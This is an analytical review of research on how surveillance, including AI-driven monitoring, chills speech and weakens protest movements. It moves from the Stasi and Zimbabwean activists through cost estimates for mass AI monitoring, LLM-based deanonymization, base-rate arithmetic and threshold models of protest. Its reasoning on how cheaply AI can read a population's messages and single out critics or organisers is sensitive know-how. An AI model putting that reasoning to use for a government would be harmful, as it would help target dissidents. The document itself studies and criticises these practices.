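The Stasi study measures trust in strangers, not protest under the dictatorship. Such trust probably matters most to people who are starting a group, because they have to approach others they don't know well. It matters less to a worker deciding whether to join a strike that their workmates have already begun. More than a quarter of Upper Silesia's people belonged to Solidarność in 1981, so many of those who were angry at the police had an organisation to join. Low trust can't have made mass protest impossible, since East Germans protested in large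 numbers in 1989.

Sabotage doesn't require trusting anyone, because a person can work slowly on their own. Surveillance may deter this kind of private resistance more easily than it deters a strike, in which each person is safer because many others take part.

Choulis and colleagues cite Steinert and Dworschak's finding that political imprisonment led to more protest in East Germany. If better-informed police make fewer arrests, as Steinert argues, they may cause less anger. A government could then weaken its opponents without provoking the public, and the numbers of prisoners and protests could both fall while organising became harder.

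The cross-national study is now better evidence on open protest than the Polish one. Secret police forces probably reduce protest on average, though nobody has separated the effect of their spying from that of their violence.

### Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda

Hager and Krakowski suggested that digital surveillance would create less anger than the Polish secret police did, because people can't see it, and less mistrust, because it doesn't need informers. Interviews with 12 people in Zimbabwe, reported in *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023), suggest that the prediction about mistrust doesn't always hold. One interviewee was a state security agent, and the others were opposition politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and leaders of civic groups whom the state had watched.

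Labour is cheap in Zimbabwe, so the state can pay people to join private WhatsApp groups and pass on screenshots. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the informers are members of the group. Police arrested one interviewee's uncle for sharing a mock prayer about the country's former president in such a group. Another interviewee learned that her partner was an agent when she saw him at a demonstration.

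These activists did not stop speaking out entirely. One said that about a third of their tweets came from people in government, business and civic groups who were too afraid to post the material themselves. But organising became harder. An activist said they gave up on large demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends, because "surveillance makes you trust no one". Another said that other women's rights organisations kept their distance from hers after her arrest, so a group can lose its allies even if its own members stay.

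*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) reports similar accounts from 44 interviews, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. A Ugandan who appeared on television said the station's owners had persuaded him to tone down his remarks, so he now spoke "in parables". Another said people could no longer organise by phone because they assumed the state was listening. The Zimbabwean quotations match those in Stevens and colleagues, so the two articles share interviews and are not independent evidence from Zimbabwe.

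Interviews like these can establish that an effect exists and how it works. They can reveal that a group has shrunk to a circle of friends or that its allies have stopped returning calls, which would be hard to learn from a count of protests. They can't show how common this is or how large the effect is across a country. The researchers chose people who had experienced surveillance or strongly suspected it, and had no comparison group of similar activists whom the state had left alone. The effect of monitoring is also hard to separate from that of violence, because Zimbabwean activists face abduction and torture.

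Murray and colleagues argue that the similarity between the accounts from the two countries makes them more than individual claims. The similarity does strengthen the evidence, but some was likely anyway, because the interviewers had chosen people with similar experiences and asked them all for examples of changed behaviour. The samples may also leave out the people surveillance affected most. Several people whom the Zimbabwe researchers approached declined or did not answer, and anyone who had given up activism altogether would have been harder to find.

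### Muslims in New York and other groups in democracies

New York police sent informers into mosques and Muslim student groups, in a programme that involved much less violence than the African cases. Both articles on Africa draw on a 2016 study of its effects by the anthropologist Arshad Ali, who spent time with Muslim students and community organisers. People feared that others in the room were informers, and they lost places where they had felt safe expressing opinions and organising. Ali describes a "fracturing" of trust within the community, which sounds much like the Zimbabwean activists' accounts.

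Ali's study is an ethnography, so it relies on close contact with a community rather than a representative sample. It shows that informers in a democracy can also damage trust, but it does not measure how many Muslim groups lost members or closed.

Stevens and colleagues summarise a 2008 study by Starr and co-authors that involved more than 70 other American organisations active in social movements. After police surveillance made them look criminal, groups suffered losses that researchers could count, unlike mistrust. They had trouble raising money and finding places to meet, new members stayed away, and some groups avoided contentious issues.

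The effects on British activists targeted by undercover police were more mixed. Stephens Griffin, who studied them, prefers "derailing" to "chilling" because surveillance deprived them of opportunities and changed what they worked on but did not make them quit. Asking them only whether they were still active would have missed most of the effect.

### The United Nations study

The widest collection of testimony is a 2026 study by Gina Romero, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, with Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, the study draws on accounts from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, all targeted by some form of digital surveillance. Some described avoiding meetings, cutting contact with certain people and leaving social media.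 Others carried on but used encrypted messages or worked less visibly.

In *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, published by Tech Policy Press, Romero explains that groups that lose their digital records also lose their institutional memory, and then have to spend time and money rebuilding what they knew. Constant stress and burnout also cause some people to leave human rights work. Both losses could weaken an association even if nobody decides to censor themselves.

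The study found serious chilling effects under both democratic and authoritarian governments. But it averaged fewer than two participants per state, too few to compare countries or show that the effect is equally strong under both kinds of government. All the participants had been targets, so the study also provides little evidence about people who are only among the millions whose data a government collects. Computer Weekly reports the study's conclusion that digital surveillance is a "systemic threat" to democracy. That may be true, but establishing it would require evidence about whole populations. Fussey and Murray also worked on both African studies, so agreement among the three is weaker support than agreement among separate teams would be.

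### How to tell whether surveillance weakens groups or provokes them

Testimony from Zimbabwe, Uganda and New York suggests that surveillance weakens organisation, and the Stasi study suggests the same less directly. None of this research counts groups, members or meetings over time in places with and without surveillance. Protest is a poor substitute for such a count, because a weakened movement can still hold a single march and a strong one may hold none while it recruits members.

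The New York police programme would be a good case for studying how surveillance affects association. Universities keep records of which student societies register, how many officers they have and how often they book rooms. Researchers could compare Muslim societies on campuses where the police had informers with Muslim societies elsewhere, and with other religious societies on the same campuses. The comparison could cover the years before and after 2011, when the public learned of the programme.

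If surveillance weakens groups, the Muslim societies on the monitored campuses should have lost members and held fewer events after 2011, relative to those on other campuses. If it provokes them, they should have grown or held more political events. A decline that began before 2011, while the programme was secret, would suggest that the informers themselves did damage, while one that began only afterwards would suggest that fear was the cause. That fear may have spread to Muslim students everywhere, in which case comparing campuses would understate the effect and comparing Muslim societies with other religious societies would be more useful.

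The same approach could work for digital surveillance if a government introduces a system in some cities before others, for reasons unrelated to unrest. Researchers would need arrest records to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of losing leaders to prison. They would also need to ask people what they knew about the system, since it can't frighten or anger those who have never heard of it. They would have to follow the groups for several years, because a burst of protest in the first month could come before a long decline in membership.

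## What AI changes in monitoring, and whether more monitoring means more silence

East Germany and Zimbabwe had to recruit and supervise every one of the informers who damaged trust there. AI monitoring does away with much of that work. It lowers the cost of watching one more person, lets an agency search speech and video that nobody had time to go through, and can infer things that people never disclosed. More monitoring won't necessarily silence people in proportion, and there is much less evidence on that than on what the software can do.

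### What it costs to watch a population

Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, reports that the Stasi at its peak employed over 90,000 people and had nearly 170,000 informers. Xu gives a ratio of one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, depending on the region. That seems to count only informers, because staff and informers together come to about one for every 63 of East Germany's roughly 16.4 million people. At the same rate, a country of 330 million, about the population of the United States, would need 1.8 million staff and 3.4 million informers. Even with all its staff and informers, East Germany kept files on only a little over a third of its people, as Marthews and Tucker note.

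Software is far cheaper. AI companies charge for text by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. Suppose each of 330 million people writes 6,700 tokens a day, or about 5,000 words, which is more than most people write. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for

330 million × 6,700 × 365 ÷ 1 million × $0.10 ≈ $80 million a year

or about 24 cents per person. The result depends heavily on the price. At $1 per million tokens the bill is about $800 million, and at $10 it is about $8 billion. A figure from actual use comes from Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, who paid between $1 and $4 to have an AI agent investigate one person's online profile. Doing that once for 330 million people would cost between $330 million and $1.3 billion. By comparison, 1.8 million Stasi-style staff at an assumed $100,000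 each would cost $180 billion a year.

The sum leaves out the model's written findings and any old messages it may need to reread to interpret new ones. It also leaves out storing the data and acting on the results. Most importantly, the agency has to get the text, which may mean breaking encryption, compelling companies to hand it over, or buying it from data brokers, as American agencies do.

Video costs more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that processing one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost $30 billion a year, or about a hundredth of a cent per frame. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union cites a lower price from the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated that Google's Gemini model could analyse 68,000 photos for $1.68. At that price, Patel's total would fall to about $8 billion. But a frame every ten seconds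 misses much of what people do. Stanley estimates that streaming the full video to a model costs roughly 10 cents an hour per camera, or nearly $90 billion a year for all the cameras.

Patel expects these costs to fall tenfold each year. If they do for even two years, the price of analysis will no longer be much of an obstacle. Access to the footage will matter more, because many of the cameras belong to shops and households.

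### Searching what agencies already hold

Agencies have long collected more than they could read. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. If the reports average 2,000 tokens each, an AI model could process a year's worth for $800 at $0.10 per million tokens. Immigration agents already search FinCEN's database about a million times a year.

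The main advance in video monitoring, according to *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026), is that an officer can now ask for something in ordinary language. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that Chinese police can use language models to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie. China has about 700 million cameras, one for every two people. Two groups of neighbouring provinces and cities have begun to pool their data, so officials can monitor more than a fifth of the population from two screens.

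Weber also describes a city management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Lenovo introduced it in March 2025 and chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities for it. In Weber's most alarming scenario, such a system bars protesters from public transport and sends messages warning their friends to avoid them. That scenario is hypothetical, and people still approve the important decisions.

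China still relies heavily on people. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent. Rulers can also use digital tools to watch the people they rely on, for example by tracking whether police patrol where they should, according to a summary of one researcher's work by Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026).

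The US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring to track immigrants, journalists and protesters, according to *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Penney. Karpa reports in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that immigration agents scan people's faces with an app and have drawn on health records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In late 2022, Karpa and a colleague had asked Americans about a hypothetical government platform that combined facial recognition with official databases and, in one version, could identify people who had joined an unauthorised protest.

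In Britain, police planned to use live facial recognition at protests on 16 May 2026. Two days before the protests, *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, predicted that this would put many people off expressing their views.

### Putting names to anonymous writing

Pseudonyms once protected most people because unmasking someone took a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real identities. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly identified 67 per cent of the users (226), and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right.

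These users had not been hiding, so people who guard their identity should be harder to find. When 99 per cent of matches had to be right, a related method linked 45 per cent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8 per cent of Reddit users across different film forums. Older methods found almost nobody in either test. Lermen and colleagues note that the models rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, so the main change is the cost.

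AI agents can also identify people by combining details that would identify nobody on their own. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested this on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Given very little information about each person, agents identified 79 per cent of people, compared with 56 per cent for an older matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes worked out who somebody was during an ordinary task, without being asked. Software can rewrite text to hide its author, but *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had tested such defences only against models working alone, without web search.

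A government that wants to know who its critics are can use this to identify who wrote some of the posts in a large pseudonymous archive, including posts from years ago, when their writers had good reason to feel safe.

### Why a good detector can still be wrong about most people

Suppose a population of 330 million includes 3,000 people who are plotting attacks, and a model correctly classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else. It flags 2,970 plotters and misses 30. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 329,997,000 people, or about 3.3 million. That is more than 1,100 innocent people for each plotter flagged.

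A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Another model with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would cut the number of innocent people flagged to 33,000 and still catch about 2,940 plotters. But both models would probably flag a novelist who researches bombs, and for the same reason.

At a cost of $4 each, an AI agent could look into all 3.3 million people for about $13 million, so false alarms don't make mass monitoring impractical for the state. They do determine how many innocent people end up with a file, a visit or a missed flight.

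A government looking for critics would also get a much smaller share of false alarms, because critics are common. If 33 million people, a tenth of the population, criticise the government online, the same model would flag 32.7 million of them and about 3 million others, so more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be critics. A tool that is useless for finding terrorists can therefore be very good at finding critics. Organisers are rare, so picking them out from other critics would again produce many false alarms, but that matters less to a ruler who doesn't mind arresting the wrong people.

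### Does more monitoring chill more?

Penney and Schneier expect AI monitoring to have a "supercharged" chilling effect because AI combines all four factors that strengthen the effect according to Penney's theory.

Schauer's theory suggests that the chilling effect should level off as monitoring increases. The expected penalty for speaking rises in proportion to the chance of being noticed, but that chance can't exceed 100%. If it is already 50%, total monitoring can only double the expected penalty. The chilling effect depends on how likely people think they are to be noticed. The writer in PEN America's survey already assumed total monitoring, so better software would change nothing for that writer unless it also changed what they expected to happen after being noticed.

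The closest thing to a test of how the amount of monitoring matters comes from a national survey that was under way in China when explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people on 12 August 2015. Surveillance and censorship on the social network Weibo rose about tenfold after the explosions. Xu compared internet users interviewed in the two weeks before the explosions with those interviewed in the two weeks after. The later group had less confidence that the law protected people who criticised the government, and more often expected officials to obstruct petitions. The change was larger in provinces where more counties had joined a police camera programme.

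The Tianjin study shows that a sudden, visible increase in monitoring can make people more pessimistic about speaking out, but it can't show how silence changes as monitoring increases. It compares only two levels of monitoring over a few weeks, and it measures what people believed about their rights, which may differ from what they said or did. People may also have lost confidence because they watched officials cover up a disaster. The Swiss experiment compared people who read more and fewer articles about data collection, and the results were no more conclusive.

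*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to locate surveillance cameras in China and compared their locations with the sites of 136,330 protests. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. There was less protest within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, and some of it may have moved 200 to 400 metres away. Adding cameras may therefore affect where people protest more than whether they do.

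### Getting used to it

Chen and Zhan's study of compliance in China also bears on whether more surveillance has more effect. Using two surveillance pilot projects that coincided with national surveys, they found that compliance surged at first and then faded, even when the surveillance was reinforced. If lawful speech follows the same pattern, each increase in AI monitoring would add less silence than the one before. But the study measured compliance with everyday rules, and people who start jaywalking again might still avoid criticising the Party.

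*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why caution fades, even among people in much greater danger. The researchers interviewed 19 North Korean defectors living without papers in China, where being caught can mean deportation to North Korea. Some became less fearful because they had learned how phones and accounts work and could protect themselves more precisely. Others relaxed because nothing bad had happened for a long time, although they understood the danger no better than before. Meng and colleagues call this second pattern "erosive habituation". The interviews took place at one point in time and rely on people's memories.

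People can also get used to surveillance they dislike. For the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, described in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) put cameras and microphones in ten homes and logged the residents' use of computers and phones. According to a news report, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), the surveillance annoyed, worried or angered all but one of the twelve participants, but they gradually got used to it. They had volunteered, though, and the researchers watching had no power to punish them.

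*How we browse* (2021) looked for the same process in web use. Its 31 participants knew that researchers were logging their browsing, and they spent as much time online in the first half of the study as in the second. Only two said they had changed their behaviour. The study had no unmonitored group, so the logging may have had either no effect or a steady one. Time spent online is also a crude measure, because a person can avoid an embarrassing site without browsing any less.

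People who get used to surveillance may relax and go back to what they did before, or they may stop noticing it because holding back has become normal. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), which compares interviews about smart homes from 2022 and 2025, found that workers moved from discomfort and occasional resistance to adapting to surveillance and internalising it. A survey that asked only whether they felt uneasy would record this as an improvement, because it would not measure whether they were still holding back.

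*Living Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes a clearer case of lasting caution. Its participants had to wear tracking devices while serving sentences in the community in China. Months after his monitoring ended, one man still worked out what was permitted before he went anywhere. Others stayed well inside boundaries that no longer existed. Unlike the people in the Finnish homes, the participants had faced consequences for breaking the rules. These are a few people's recollections, and monitoring under a criminal sentence is extreme, but the accounts fit Penney's claim that a personal threat is what makes the difference.

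### Human and automated watchers

Experiments suggest that AI monitoring might chill people more than human monitoring does if they fear that a machine will misread them, or less if they feel that nobody is really looking.

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) describes two experiments in which students on a video call were asked to come up with ideas for a theme park. Some believed that an AI was evaluating them, while others believed a research assistant was. Partway through, all of them received a message that they weren't producing enough ideas. In the first experiment, with 157 students, those under AI surveillance then came up with an average of 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for the others, and 31 per cent criticised the surveillance, compared with 7 per cent. The second experiment, with tighter controls, found smaller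 differences in the same direction.

Producing fewer ideas could be a kind of chilling effect or a protest. Schlund and Zitek favour protest, and suggest that students resisted because they felt less free. Their data support this explanation for the students' criticism but not for the number of ideas.

Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had argued the opposite, that people find tracking less unpleasant when they believe no human is watching. Schlund and Zitek think both can be true, depending on what the information is for. They asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre. People felt less free when monitored by an algorithm than by a person if the purpose was to judge their performance, but there was no clear difference if it was to help them improve. Police monitoring is much closer to judging people's performance than to helping them improve.

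Xu tested the effects of political surveillance in a 2019 field experiment with 539 students at two Chinese universities. The students read about a dormitory dispute in which they could join an online complaint to the Ministry of Education. Some read that the university was watching students online, some that it was using student informers, and some that the university didn't know who was taking part. In the main analysis, informers lowered trust in other students by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and digital surveillance lowered it by 0.6. But the two had similar effects on the share of other students they expected to join, which fell from an average of 44 per cent by 18 percentage points with informers and 16 with digital surveillance. Digital surveillance also reduced students' own willingness to take part by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

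Digital surveillance deterred students at least as well as informers did and upset them less, whereas the American students minded the AI more than the human watcher. But that watcher was a research assistant on a video call, who is much less threatening than a friend who reports on you. Neither study tested whether people say less about politics when a model reads their messages than when an official does, or when a computer merely stores them, which is the most important question for AI monitoring.

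### What people tell chatbots

People ask chatbots things they might otherwise have asked a doctor or a close friend, or kept to themselves. The resulting logs are a kind of record that hardly existed before, and they can identify people even without names. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on transcripts of 33 interviews in which scientists had talked to an AI about their research. The AI company Anthropic had removed identifying details before publishing them, but the agent still correctly named nine of the scientists, as far as the researchers could verify.

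In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine women worried about government access to conversations on subjects such as abortion. They feared that certain words, or the state they lived in, could lead a system to flag them as criminals. Others saw little risk because they considered the questions normal. Chinese women interviewed for *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) thought their chats with an "AI boyfriend" on the social app Soul were private until the character replied "Please don't say that" and the conversation ended.

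These interviews show that the fear exists, but not how many questions go unasked. A related 2025 study by Penney and others, cited by Daoust-Braun and colleagues, found that views of Wikipedia articles on period-tracking apps fell after the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision on abortion. The decision allowed states to punish something that had been a constitutional right. This made existing data more dangerous, even though the decision gave no one a new way to monitor women.

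### Why visible punishment may matter more than coverage

Surveillance chills speech only if people know or suspect that someone is watching. People who are unaware of it keep talking, and what they say helps to identify them, so identification works best when the monitoring is hidden. According to Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing*, digital surveillance and censorship in autocracies are largely concealed from the public.

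Even people who are afraid protect themselves only against the monitoring they understand. The North Koreans, who had grown up with neighbours informing on each other, worried about what they said and which photos were on their phones, but often overlooked network records of who contacted whom and from where. So they spoke less freely but were still easy to trace.

In the conference paper on Chinese protests, cities with more facial recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were also dense. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the police find organisers and intervene before a protest grows. But cities that buy it may differ in other ways, such as having larger police budgets, which could account for the link. If the paper's explanation is right, most of the effect comes from identifying particular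 people rather than from frightening the public.

Fear seems to depend more on consequences. In *Under Watchful Eyes* (2024), the political scientist Zhaowen Guo found that many Chinese citizens knew the risks of surveillance but didn't feel personally at risk, since they rarely came across cases involving people like themselves. Guo also studied the neighbourhood workers who visit residents, settle complaints and warn people about the consequences of protesting. Having more of these workers made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, but having more cameras did not.

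AI can make consequences visible too. Schneier and Penney describe Lao Duan, a man who lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face at a major junction, and an electronic billboard displayed it with his name, his identity number and a message that he was untrustworthy. The display showed passers-by that the system worked and could do the same to them. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026), from the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that governments monitor protests partly to signal that taking part may have consequences later.

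Secretly reading and filing every message may therefore chill speech very little, and a government could chill it far more by reading a thousandth as many messages and publicizing a few fines on television. AI makes both approaches cheaper, so how quiet people become will depend on how governments use it.

Schneier and Penney expect systems that detect every offence and fine the offender at once, like speed cameras for everything. Such systems would make people obey, but they might chill lawful speech less than Schneier and Penney suggest. Penney's theory holds that uncertainty strengthens the chilling effect, and a system that punished every clear offence and nothing else would leave little uncertainty. A system that made frequent mistakes, or enforced vague rules only against some people, would chill more lawful speech. Frequent mistakes are likely, given the false alarms described above.

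### What nobody has measured

There is no data for several steps in the argument that AI will greatly increase the chilling effect. No published study appears to have measured lawful political speech at several levels of AI monitoring, or followed the same people for years as monitoring increased. Nor has anyone counted the questions people stop asking chatbots once they learn who can read the logs.

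An AI company could fill some of these gaps with a trial that offered volunteers a free chatbot for a year. It would truthfully tell each volunteer how much of their conversation a reviewer would read: none, 1 per cent, 10 per cent or all of it. Among volunteers with a reviewer, it would randomly vary whether the reviewer was a person or a model, and whether the volunteer received a notice each time the reviewer flagged something. Each month, the company would count lawful but sensitive questions, along with harmless ones for comparison.

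If the chilling effect grows with the amount of monitoring, sensitive questions should fall at each increase and stay down. If the effect levels off, most of the fall should come between no monitoring and 1 per cent. If people get used to monitoring, the groups should ask sensitive questions at increasingly similar rates over the year, except perhaps people who keep receiving notices. If 10 per cent of users would normally ask a sensitive question in a given month, detecting a fall to 9 per cent would take about 13,500 people in each of 13 groups, or some 175,000 in all. Researchers couldn't ethically threaten anyone with arrest, so the trial would probably understate the chilling effect a government could cause.

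Police forces could provide a natural experiment. Many already have cameras and are now adding software that searches the footage, which changes the monitoring without changing what people see in the street. Suppose some cities announce the software and others don't. If silence depends on people knowing about the software, attendance at lawful meetings and marches should fall only in the cities that announce it. If the software helps police identify organisers whether or not people know about it, arrests of organisers should rise in both groups of cities.

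## How monitoring could entrench whoever controls it

Monitoring entrenches whoever controls it only if it lowers the chance that they will be removed from power, and keeps it low. Fewer protesters or more arrests of organisers don't necessarily have that effect. The chance of removal could fall and stay low because people stay silent when others do, because police find organisers before a movement forms, or because software replaces staff who might have refused an order.

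### How silence spreads through a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how individual decisions to join a riot combine. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest, and the person with threshold 1 joins. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are protesting.

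Now suppose fear of surveillance keeps five of them at home. If the five have thresholds of 1 to 5, one person protests alone, because the next most willing person will join only once six others are protesting. If the five have thresholds of 95 to 99, the other 95 people all protest. A study of average effects would find the same 5 per cent chill in both cases.

This crowd is unusually fragile, because a single gap among the lowest thresholds stops the protest from spreading. Granovetter shows that if crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a city with the same even spread of thresholds, about half end up with one protester or none, even without surveillance.

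Thresholds that follow a bell curve are more realistic. Granovetter set the average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the number of protesters gradually rises to about six. Just beyond that point, the number of protesters jumps to nearly 100, though the average person is no more willing to protest than before.

The same method shows the effect of a small, uniform chill. Suppose surveillance makes everyone wait for two more protesters before joining, which raises the average threshold from 25 to 27.

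| Standard deviation of thresholds | Protesters without the chill | Protesters with the chill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | Nearly 100 | 4 |
| 20 | Nearly 100 | Nearly 100 |

So even a precise measurement of how much surveillance frightens the average person isn't enough to predict whether it will stop a protest. Researchers would also need to know how people vary in the number of others they need to see taking part before they join, and the experiments on chilling effects didn't measure this. The closest evidence is a field experiment at two Chinese universities, in which digital surveillance lowered the share of other students expected to join a complaint from 44 to 28 per cent. A student who would join only if at least a third of the others did would take part without the surveillance and stay out with it.

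The harm from surveillance also depends on whom it frightens. In Kazakhstan, a reminder of surveillance had the largest effect on people who followed foreign media and were otherwise the most willing to answer political questions. If such people also tend to start protests, the chilling effect does more damage than its average size suggests. But people willing to protest when almost no one else does may be the most committed and the hardest to scare.

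A temporary fright can have a lasting effect. If people need to see an average of 25 others protesting before they join, with a standard deviation of 12, a protest that has already drawn everyone will hold together. If police clear the square and the protest has to start again from nothing, only about four people come back, even though nobody is more afraid than before. The crowd may therefore not re-form even after the fear has worn off, which is a possible answer to Chen and Zhan's finding that people get used to surveillance.

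An organiser can undo this by persuading ten people to arrive together, because in that crowd ten protesters are enough to draw in an eleventh and eventually everyone else.

Friends can help in a similar way. In Granovetter's example, someone will join a protest once half the crowd has, but counts each friend as two strangers. If 48 of 100 people are protesting, this person would otherwise stay out. But if they have 20 friends in the crowd and 15 are protesting, they see the protest as 52.5 per cent of the crowd and join. Surveillance that makes friends avoid each other removes this help. Even with friendships, though, the protest rarely grew beyond five or ten people when Granovetter's colleague simulated a crowd where no one had a threshold of 1.

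Fewer gatherings also mean fewer chances for a large protest to develop. If each gathering has a 10 per cent chance of growing into one, the chance that none does is 35 per cent with ten gatherings and 59 per cent with five. Monitoring that discourages ordinary meetings could therefore prevent large protests even if it has no effect on people once a protest begins.

### Silence also misleads the ruler

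In Granovetter's model people can see how many others are protesting, but they can't see how many would like to. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on this difference. A person in Kuran's model publicly sides with the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of the public, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side with the opposition. F is what they gain or lose by being known as an opponent of the government, and f is what they gain or lose by being known as a supporter. Each side becomes more rewarding to join as it grows. The person's private opinion, x, runs from 0 for full agreement with the government to 1 for full agreement with the opposition. N is the satisfaction of saying something close to what they believe. The model leaves out the hope of changing the government, because one person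 makes so little difference.

Surveillance lowers F by making punishment more likely. Some opponents then pretend to support the government, so S falls. Opposition becomes lonelier and more dangerous, which leads more people to pretend. Private opinions needn't change. For the same reason, a small shock that makes the opposition look bigger can reverse the process. People also dislike pretending, as Kuran stressed in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, and many are therefore ready to stop when it seems safe.

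Rulers can be as badly misled as anyone. Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest base of support. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsar's wife dismissed a general strike in the capital as a "hooligan movement". In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

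Kuran's article appeared in 1989, the year East Germany's government collapsed. Two months before the Berlin Wall opened that November, the country had seemed quiet, according to the magazine Commonweal. By 9 October, demonstrations in Leipzig had grown to some 70,000 people, according to the *Introductory Essay* from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. A month later an official mistakenly announced on television that the border would open at once. Crowds rushed to the checkpoints, and the guards let them through.

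The Stasi couldn't prevent this, even with all its staff and informers. A Stasi member quoted in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) said the service had feared the people more than the people had reason to fear the service. East Germany isn't a clean test of Kuran's theory, because the shock there wasn't small. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had given people good reason to doubt that Soviet troops would crush a protest.

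AI monitoring could tell rulers more about what people think, since private messages and browsing records reveal more than public slogans do. But to predict a revolt, a ruler would need to know both who is unhappy and how each person would react to seeing others protest, which people may not know about themselves. In the bell-curve example, a crowd with a standard deviation of 12 produces four protesters and a crowd with a standard deviation of 13 produces nearly 100, though the two would look nearly identical in an intelligence report.

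Widespread silence can keep a government in power for decades without making it secure. Leaders of successful revolutions often repress people who fought beside them, and Kuran suggests they do this because they remember how quickly the last government's support disappeared.

### Finding organisers before a movement forms

A ruler who can't predict a revolt can still try to remove the people who would start it. In Granovetter's crowd, where thresholds are evenly spread, police who know everyone's threshold can prevent the protest by arresting only the person with threshold 0. If they arrest one person at random without that knowledge, the protest stops growing when it reaches that person's threshold, which leaves about 50 protesters on average.

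Rulers rarely know what their people really think of them. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described what political scientists call the dictator's dilemma, in which a dictator can't tell whether people truly worship him or only pretend to because he demands it. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, quote Wintrobe and give the example of Augusto Pinochet. After 15 years of repressive rule in Chile, Pinochet was confident he would win a 1988 referendum on extending his rule, but he lost.

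In Xu's theory, a dictator pays for public services because of this ignorance. Suppose a ruler faces ten organisers and can either arrest them all or spend 100 units on clinics and schools, which would stop other people from joining them. Suppose also that each arrest, through police time and public anger, is as bad for the ruler as spending 1 unit. If only one suspect in 20 is an organiser, the police have to arrest 200 people to catch all ten, so the ruler is better off funding the clinics and schools. If surveillance raises the rate to one in two, 20 arrests are enough, and the ruler can stop funding these services. The two options are equal when one suspect in ten is an organiser.

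The figures are invented, but Xu's model has the same kind of switching point. Public services suit a ruler who doesn't know who the opponents are, because anyone can use them. Paying only selected opponents would cost more with each person paid, and unequal benefits can cause protests among those left out. Trust is also a problem on both sides, because the ruler can stop paying once the danger has passed.

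Xu's model applies only where the government can act on what it learns and organisers are hard to replace. If someone else takes over the day after each arrest, the police have to keep making arrests, and clinics may again be the better use of money. Because people who see arrests also learn to hide their views, Xu expects governments to publicise a few cases as a warning while keeping most of their repression and surveillance secret. Admitting to many arrests would also reveal how many opponents they have.

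### Whether the opposition can use the same technology

Xu holds people's internet access constant and asks what happens as surveillance improves. Dragu and Lupu study a technology that makes both repression and organising easier. In their model, a government chooses how much effort, r, to put into stopping an opposition before it can mobilise, and the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

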